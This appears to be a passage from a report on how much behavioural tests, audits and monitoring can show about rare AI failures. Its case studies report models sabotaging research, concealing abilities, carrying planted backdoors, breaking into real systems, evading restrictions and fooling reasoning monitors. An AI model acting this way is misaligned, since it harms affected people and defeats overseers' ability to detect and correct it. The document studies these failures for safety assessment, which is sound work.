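Forecasts from the riskiest test queries work if risk increases gradually from one query to the next. A deliberate choice might not be gradual, since a model could be almost certain not to act in one situation and almost certain to act in a slightly more favourable one. In the multiple-choice experiments on power-seeking, though, the probability of the misaligned answer varied smoothly enough for Jones and colleagues to forecast its value on the worst prompt to within 5 percentage points on average. And if a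 model acts on its aim with the same small probability on every query, as in one of the Alignment Research Center's examples, an accurate measurement on any one query would be right for all of them.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how well the proposal models used in importance sampling cover the ways a real model fails. They drew a billion short answers from a small language model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, and used text searches to find seven kinds of behaviour, such as swearing or using a Chinese character. This gave them examples of behaviours with probabilities as low as about one in 100,000. They then calculated the probability that each proposal model assigned to those examples.

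No method both matched the original model's failures closely and needed little computation. In one comparison, a proposal model was made by choosing a suitable system prompt. Among its failures, the genuine examples were typically about 80 billion times less probable than they should have been. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, an accurate estimate would need roughly that many failures from the proposal model. Activation steering, the technique that Angell and colleagues used, did even worse in this comparison. A proposal model trained on genuine examples was typically off by a factor of only about 22, but building it took 3.7 million model runs. Much of that computation goes into running the original model until it fails, which importance sampling is supposed to avoid.

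If current methods can't reproduce the different ways a small model swears in 50 tokens, an assessor shouldn't assume they cover everything a frontier agent might do over thousands of steps. Swearing isn't a goal-directed failure, though, and a chosen failure might be easier to cover if the model always carried it out the same way.

Splitting needs a score that rises before the failure. Xun and colleagues excluded methods that depend on such scores because most unwanted behaviours either happen or don't, and because each behaviour needs its own carefully designed score.

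A model's internal activity might provide a score for harmful decisions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that read the activations of models trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. The classifiers ranked cases where a model was about to misbehave above normal ones more than 99 percent of the time. This is encouraging for monitoring, but splitting also needs the signal to rise gradually while the model is still far from acting.

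### Harmful acts that look like honest work

An estimate of the failure rate counts only the harmful acts that a detector can recognise. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, tested detection by having a human expert play a misaligned model. The expert produced 10 honest and 12 sabotaged records of AI safety experiments. Twenty-five auditors then judged individual records, with AI assistance and 90 minutes of active work per record.

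At one threshold of suspicion, the human auditors caught 51 percent of the sabotaged records and wrongly flagged 31 percent of the honest ones. An honest record was therefore only 1.4 times as likely to pass as a sabotaged one. Overall, the auditors did not do significantly better than chance, and they failed to even partially identify 16 of the 33 acts of sabotage. The best AI models seemed to do better than the human auditors, but the experiment was too small to be sure.

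False alarms would also be a serious problem. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of real projects were sabotaged, about 98 percent of the projects auditors flagged would not have been sabotaged.

The expert knew the honest results before starting the sabotage, an advantage a real AI saboteur might not have. Still, the experiment shows that detectors can be weak when the harm is a wrong conclusion rather than a deleted database. In Kovařík and colleagues' game, a misaligned assistant that can do some harm without risking detection never behaves entirely well. More tests can deter it only from harm the evaluator would notice.

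### Is a passed test strong enough evidence?

A developer could ask whether the model is a *schemer*, a misaligned model that deliberately tries to get around safety measures, instead of estimating a failure rate. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* that behavioural tests probably can't show that a model isn't a schemer.

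Shlegeris's example starts with a 20 percent probability that the model is a schemer and a developer who will accept a 1 percent chance of releasing one. The tests must then block 95 percent of schemers, because 5 percent of 20 percent is 1 percent. Shlegeris concludes that the results must be about 20 times as likely for a non-schemer as for a schemer. A test that is wrong 10 percent of the time gives a factor of only 9, since 90 percent of non-schemers pass and so do 10 percent of schemers.

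The figure of 20 is about right. If the test also blocks 10 percent of non-schemers, as Shlegeris allows, the exact factor is 18. A stricter developer might want a model that has passed the test to have only a 1 percent probability of being a schemer, which requires a factor of about 25. The 90 percent test would leave that probability at 2.7 percent.

The figure of 9 depends on both kinds of error being equally common. A test that missed 1 percent of schemers and wrongly flagged 12 percent of non-schemers would also be right about 90 percent of the time in this example, but passing it would lower the odds of scheming by a factor of 88. The developer should therefore care much more about misses than about overall accuracy. If a test misses 10 percent of schemers, passing it cannot lower the odds by more than a factor of 10, even if the test never raises a false alarm.

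The starting probability matters just as much.

| Probability of scheming before the test | Factor needed to reach 1% | Probability after passing the 90% test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 25 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 99 | 10% |

Someone whose initial estimate is below about 8 percent could reasonably accept the test that Shlegeris considers too weak. Behavioural tests can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what to believe before running them.

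Shlegeris doubts that real red-teaming is anywhere near 90 percent reliable in this sense, and guesses that it might provide a factor of 2 but would struggle to provide a factor of 10. One difficulty is that harmless models also make strange mistakes, and a hard enough search can make almost any model misbehave. A developer may not know whether bad behaviour came from a schemer or a confused model, or whether a search that found none was good enough. Shlegeris does think tests could provide strong evidence that a model *is* a schemer, for example if it responded to an apparent chance to escape with a series of carefully chosen, incriminating actions.

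### One decision behind every test

Two independent tests that are each right 90 percent of the time would together shift the odds by a factor of 81, well over what Shlegeris requires. But the 10 percent error may reflect doubt about whether this kind of test works on schemers at all. In that case, a schemer that passes the first test will probably pass the second too.

Kaur argues more generally that if a model makes one decision about how to behave whenever it believes it is being tested, all the test results depend on that decision. Together, the results can't provide more evidence about whether the model is safe than knowing the decision would.

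Suppose that half of all dangerous models would behave perfectly in every test, that the other half would fail 1 percent of tests, and that safe models never fail. A hundred clean tests would then multiply the odds that a model is safe by about 1.5. A thousand would multiply them by about 2, and so would a million. Someone who began with a 20 percent probability that the model was dangerous could never get below 11 percent by running more tests. To multiply the odds by 20, the assessor would need some reason other than the test results to believe that at most 5 percent of dangerous models would behave perfectly in tests.

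More varied tests don't help if the same decision determines all the results. Evidence from the model's training or internals could avoid the limit, as long as the decision doesn't affect that evidence too. Kaur acknowledges that the argument doesn't prove how tight the limit is for real models. The argument is also weaker if a model has to judge each situation afresh, because it can then make mistakes.

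### Why a deceptive model might give itself away

The Alignment Research Center argues that even a rough estimate of a tiny failure rate could expose a deceptive model, because however good the model is at recognising tests, it will probably mistake one for real use now and then and attempt something catastrophic.

Suppose a malign model takes a catastrophic action once in a billion tests, and a benign model would take the same action by accident once in 10^20. Both models would almost certainly pass a million ordinary tests. But another method of estimating the two rates could be off by a factor of 10,000 in either direction and still distinguish the models.

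If the mistakes are more common, ordinary testing is enough. If every deceptive model makes at least three such mistakes per million tests, a million clean tests lower the odds that a model is deceptive by a factor of 20, which is what Shlegeris asks for. This partly answers Kaur, because a deceptive model that makes mistakes doesn't produce the same results as a safe one. For rarer mistakes, the assessor would need a method that doesn't depend on observing one, such as the Center's still unproven analysis of model internals.

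The argument is more convincing for plans that take many steps, since each step is another chance to make a mistake. Anthropic (2025) drew a similar distinction in a pilot risk report. Some of its evidence was strongly reassuring about harm that would require long, reliable and undetected execution, but less reassuring about harm from one-off actions.

The Center concedes that its argument fails if a deceptive model knows it will meet an opportunity that the testers don't know about or can't reproduce. A model that acts only on that opportunity never fails in the tests, so even a perfect estimate of its failure rate on test inputs would be zero. The Center hopes to include everything the model knows about its future inputs in the estimate, but that would require extracting knowledge from a model that may be hiding it, which is also a hard unsolved problem.

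### When real opportunities are few

Shlegeris makes an exception for models that will have far fewer chances to cause a catastrophe than tests. For 1,000 opportunities and a million equally tempting tests, the worst-case formula gives a 0.037 percent chance that the model passes and then causes a catastrophe. This limit holds even if the model chooses its failure rate strategically, because the formula already uses the most dangerous rate.

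The result still holds only if the model can't tell the tests from the real opportunities. But making a few kinds of opportunity realistic is much easier than imitating everything that happens in deployment. Shlegeris adds that when there are so few opportunities, developers can probably reduce the risk more by guarding each one directly than by running more tests.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

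Researchers can test audits by training models to misbehave and seeing whether auditors notice. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and compared them with two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

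The auditor classified all five models correctly. The automated agent, working alone, identified only one saboteur, because averages over thousands of conversations hid the few incriminating ones. The audit found sabotage even in models that did something blatant on less than 1 percent of ordinary customers' coding tasks. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and they note that a model that recognised the audit might have behaved better.

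*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, in which the auditors did much worse. One team trained two models to conceal their abilities in some tests, and gave three benign models odd habits as decoys. After 160 person-hours, a second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two concealing models and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

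Training on one correct answer restored the full abilities of both concealing models, so this behaviour may be easier to remove than to detect. The same training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement couldn't prove that a model had been concealing anything.

In *AuditBench*, a larger experiment, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary conversation and 58 percent with the best additional tool. That tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned the behaviour from examples and then received the stronger form of training against confessing it. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the investigator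 would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

A failed audit can also mean that there was nothing to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that only seven of 13 AuditBench models showed their planted behaviour clearly enough to meet preset criteria. The paper's detection method worked on all seven.

### Searching for hidden triggers

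Some planted behaviours are much closer to the trigger version of the engineering assistant. A *backdoor* makes a model behave differently when its input contains a specific trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) let a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter write freely 512 times, and only one output was related to the planted behaviour. Rarer triggers would be even harder to find by sampling.

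Specialised tools do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. But the scanner offers no formal guarantee and could miss triggers that depend on context. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for traces of backdoors in how training changed a model's weights. Its method detected every planted backdoor, but in one test it also flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained slightly differently. A correction removed both false alarms.

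The last column of the next table gives the highest miss rate compatible with each result at 95 percent confidence, assuming the planted cases are independent.

| Audit | Planted cases caught | Clean models wrongly flagged | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues, human and agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 63% |
| Taylor and colleagues, before training was allowed | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 97% |
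| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 24% |
| Weight comparison, after the correction | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 | 6% |

The 6 percent figure is too optimistic because the 50 models were variations on four designs. If only the designs count as independent, the bound is 53 percent. Even taken at face value, a clean result from Microsoft's scanner gives a factor of about 8, well short of 20. To show that an audit misses at most 5 percent of schemers, its developers would need it to catch 59 out of 59 independent planted cases.

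Those cases would also have to resemble real schemers. The models in these experiments learned the planted behaviours through direct reward or imitation, whereas a schemer would misbehave because of its goals. Taylor and colleagues think a model that reasons about its strategy could be easier to detect, because its reasoning might reveal the plan, or harder, because it could adapt to the auditors.

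None of these audits estimated how often a model would fail in deployment. Eshra and colleagues estimated how often two frontier models would give overlong answers, but a model can do that without having a harmful aim. As of December 2026, no published method has established an upper bound on how often a frontier model would choose to cause serious harm in deployment, except by assuming that it makes the same choices there as in tests.

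## Checking published safety evidence against these limits

To work out what a published safety result supports, a reader needs five facts:

1. *The behaviour counted.* A model's record of refusing rude requests is weak evidence about whether it would delete a database.
2. *The number of independent trials.* Twenty runs of one scenario are worth less than one run each of twenty scenarios.
3. *The source of the situations.* A bound covers only the kinds of situation in the tests, and only if the model behaves the same way in use.
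4. *The judge's error.* If the judge misses failures, the true bound is higher.
5. *The exposure.* The same failure rate can be harmless over a thousand uses and disastrous over a billion.

Suppose a developer reports that an agent never sabotaged its work in 2,000 test runs. If all the runs were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the sabotage rate would be 0.15 percent. But if they came from 100 scenarios with 20 runs each, and results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.1, the correction for correlated prompts would reduce them to the equivalent of about 690 independent runs and raise the bound to 0.43 percent. If the judge also missed one act of sabotage in ten, the bound would rise to 0.48 percent.

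If the agent meets 10,000 real opportunities for sabotage, the test results are compatible with it committing about 48 acts of sabotage. Keeping the chance of even one act to 1 percent would require a failure rate of about one in a million per opportunity, about 4,800 times lower than the upper bound from the tests.

Kaur offers developers a 22-entry template for reporting a failure-free result. The entries include the unit of each trial and the correlation between trials, but there is no separate entry for the judge's miss rate or for exposure, so a reader would have to find those elsewhere.

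Developers have often left out even basic facts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025, and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave the correlation between trials.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports harmful results by prompt, but a deployment claim needs the rate per response, because that is what users receive. The model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

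### What eight evaluation suites can certify

Kaur also audited eight widely used evaluation suites by comparing their sizes with the sample sizes that different claims require. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 100 at 95 percent confidence, but none has the 2,995 needed for one in 1,000. The next table shows the same calculation for five of the suites, assuming their prompts are independent.

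| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound after a clean run | Chance that a model failing once in 1,000 passes | Times larger needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 | Times larger needed to rule out 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1 in 84 | 78% | 12 | 1,200 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 1 in 105 | 73% | 10 | 960 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1 in 134 | 67% | 7.5 | 750 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1 in 174 | 59% | 5.8 | 580 |
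| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 1 in 701 | 12% | 1.4 | 140 |

For the engineering assistant's target of one in a hundred billion, even SafetyBench would have to be about 140 million times larger.

The table overstates the evidence from two of the suites. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that reveal whether a model refuses too much, so a perfect score puts no limit on how often the model gives harmful answers. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Kaur acknowledges that the suites measure different things, but includes them all because people cite them to support the same kind of claim.

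Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes even more prompts. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. With AdvBench, the chance would be only 23 percent.

The suites' prompts also differ from what people usually ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries and found that prompts within the suites resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This difference matters less for catastrophic harm, because the queries came from ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

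Most benchmarks also test only for failures that people have already anticipated. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 tested for known risks with predetermined triggers, and only two tested for entirely unforeseen risks.

### Tests that tempt a model to sabotage its monitors

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) covers a much more serious behaviour, sabotage of safety monitoring. It reports that Google's model did not do this in tests built to tempt it. To calculate an upper bound on the sabotage rate from zero observed cases, a reader needs the number of scenarios and the number of runs per scenario.

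*Gram* (2026), an earlier Google experiment, put Gemini models into 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs, and many of these cases came from overeagerness, including excessive role-playing. A model that still misbehaved 2 percent of the time would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 149 independent runs without misbehaving, so about 150 clean runs would be good evidence of improvement on those tests. But if only the 17 scenarios counted as independent, a clean record would give an upper bound of 16 percent on the misbehavior rate, which is too high to show improvement.

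*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes two sources of situations for such tests: simulated workplaces, like those in *Gram*, and *honeypots*, which are apparent opportunities to misbehave. Google built the honeypots from the real code of its own alignment research, which should make them harder to recognise as tests. Both methods test coding agents, so the results don't extend to a model that runs a power station.

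A reader should also look for a measure of whether the model can recognise the tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, alongside tests of whether four models would sabotage safety research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on the scope and key assumptions of its assessment of loss-of-control risks. Any bound a reader computes from the tests depends on assumptions like these.

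### Percentages from monitoring

Anthropic has published rates from automated monitoring of its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the model's system card, the monitors found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. They found clear dishonesty and unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002 percent each, and no overtly malicious actions.

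These rates are low, but a billion completions could still include up to 100,000 cases of getting around restrictions and 2,000 unauthorised data transfers. The result for malicious actions has no percentage, and calculating a bound would require knowing how many completions the monitors checked.

The other percentages help estimate that number. If the monitors found even one unauthorised transfer, and the rate was below 0.0002 percent, they must have checked more than 500,000 completions. Finding no malicious action in 500,000 completions would give an upper bound of six per million, or 6,000 per billion. The real number of completions could be far larger, which would lower the bound, but any missed cases would raise it.

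The same summary reports that Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18 to 25 percent of some coding tests, compared with 40 to 48 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Testers wrote the beginning of the model's output in these tests. The test rates are consistent with the monitoring rates because the tests measured what the model does once it is in a bad situation, while the monitoring also reflected how rarely it gets into one.

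Sometimes a developer's overall conclusion includes no number. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic calling the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". A reader can't tell whether "very low" is above or below a 1 percent tolerance. Still, the claim is modest, and it would be unfair to criticise Anthropic for not proving a rate of one in a hundred billion.

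### Nine runs out of 43

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has produced a record of both how many test runs went wrong and how many there were in total. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on. The safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off.

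Nine out of 43 is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 10 to 36 percent. Forty-three runs are enough to show that the behaviour is common in this situation, but they provide little evidence about other situations because they all involved the same kind of task. Applying the 21 percent to ordinary users would be the same mistake as applying a clean AdvBench score to an agent with access to a power station.

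In UK AISI's sabotage tests, Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6. UK AISI has cautioned that these tests cover only a limited number of scenarios and that models may detect that they are being tested.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

The largest count in these records comes from a search for past incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that most worried the company, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and 15 systems installed it.

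Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

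The four incidents involved seven runs, six of them in the first three incidents. The resulting rates depend enormously on the choice of denominator.

| Transcripts | Number | Rate of known incidents | Upper bound for worse acts, if the search missed none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those in the wider search | 481 million | 1 in 69 million | 1 in 160 million |
| Those that Claude reviewed | 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 3.1 million |
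| Those in the July search | 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 47,000 |

The first row is the least useful, although it looks the most reassuring, because most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to attack a real system. The last row is closest to a rate per opportunity, but its transcripts come from several models and many repeated tests, so they are not independent trials of any one model.

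The four known incidents also provide a small test of the search, which found all of them. This puts an upper bound of 53 percent on its miss rate, and a miss rate that high would roughly double the first two bounds for worse acts. The test was easy because Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like.

Some misses may not be random. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. They might also miss a more harmful action if the model's reasoning gave a plausible justification for it. The initial scan also looked only for signs of internet access, so the search provides no evidence about harm that doesn't require it, such as secretly weakening a company's code.

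When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful act in about 80 percent of runs of one test, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. To estimate how often this would happen in deployment, an assessor would have to multiply these rates by how often such situations arise. If one run in 100,000 had a similar configuration error, a 30 percent rate would mean three harmful acts per million runs.

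In the recreated situations, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic considers the misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But it acknowledges that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, and that nobody yet knows how to build tests that represent a model's behaviour in deployment.

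Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case of a model breaking out of a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment, in recent internal evaluations. This claim covers only evaluations that used the company's sandbox tools, and Anthropic adds that models took advantage of sandboxes that people had set up incorrectly.

### A false tip that took 72 days to find

Milder misbehaviour can reach real websites without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

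- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the hacking incidents.

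Calculating a rate requires the number of cases and the number of runs searched, and a count of four kinds of behaviour gives neither. The 481 million transcripts can't be used as the denominator, because Anthropic's result from that search concerned only acts at least as severe as the hacking incidents. For the same reason, these milder cases don't contradict that result.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms. The police system marked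 the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

The model sent the tip on 18 July. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The fourth hacking incident took place in January and came to light in August. A recent record can therefore look clean because nobody has found the failures yet. If failures typically take two months to find, three months of apparently clean use provide little more evidence of safety than one month would if failures were found immediately.

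A company would notice some more serious acts sooner, such as the deletion of its main database. Hidden sabotage could take longer to detect because it might not leave an obvious trace.

The milder cases are also a poor guide to how often more serious ones will happen. Road injuries can help predict road deaths because the ratio between them is well established, but an assessor has no such ratio for false police tips and deleted databases. Carelessness with forms might not lead a model to delete a database, and it might be absent in a model that intends to delete one.

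Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A developer can restrict its tests this way far more easily than a product that customers depend on. If the engineering assistant handled a billion projects a year, it would complete about 200 million in 72 days.
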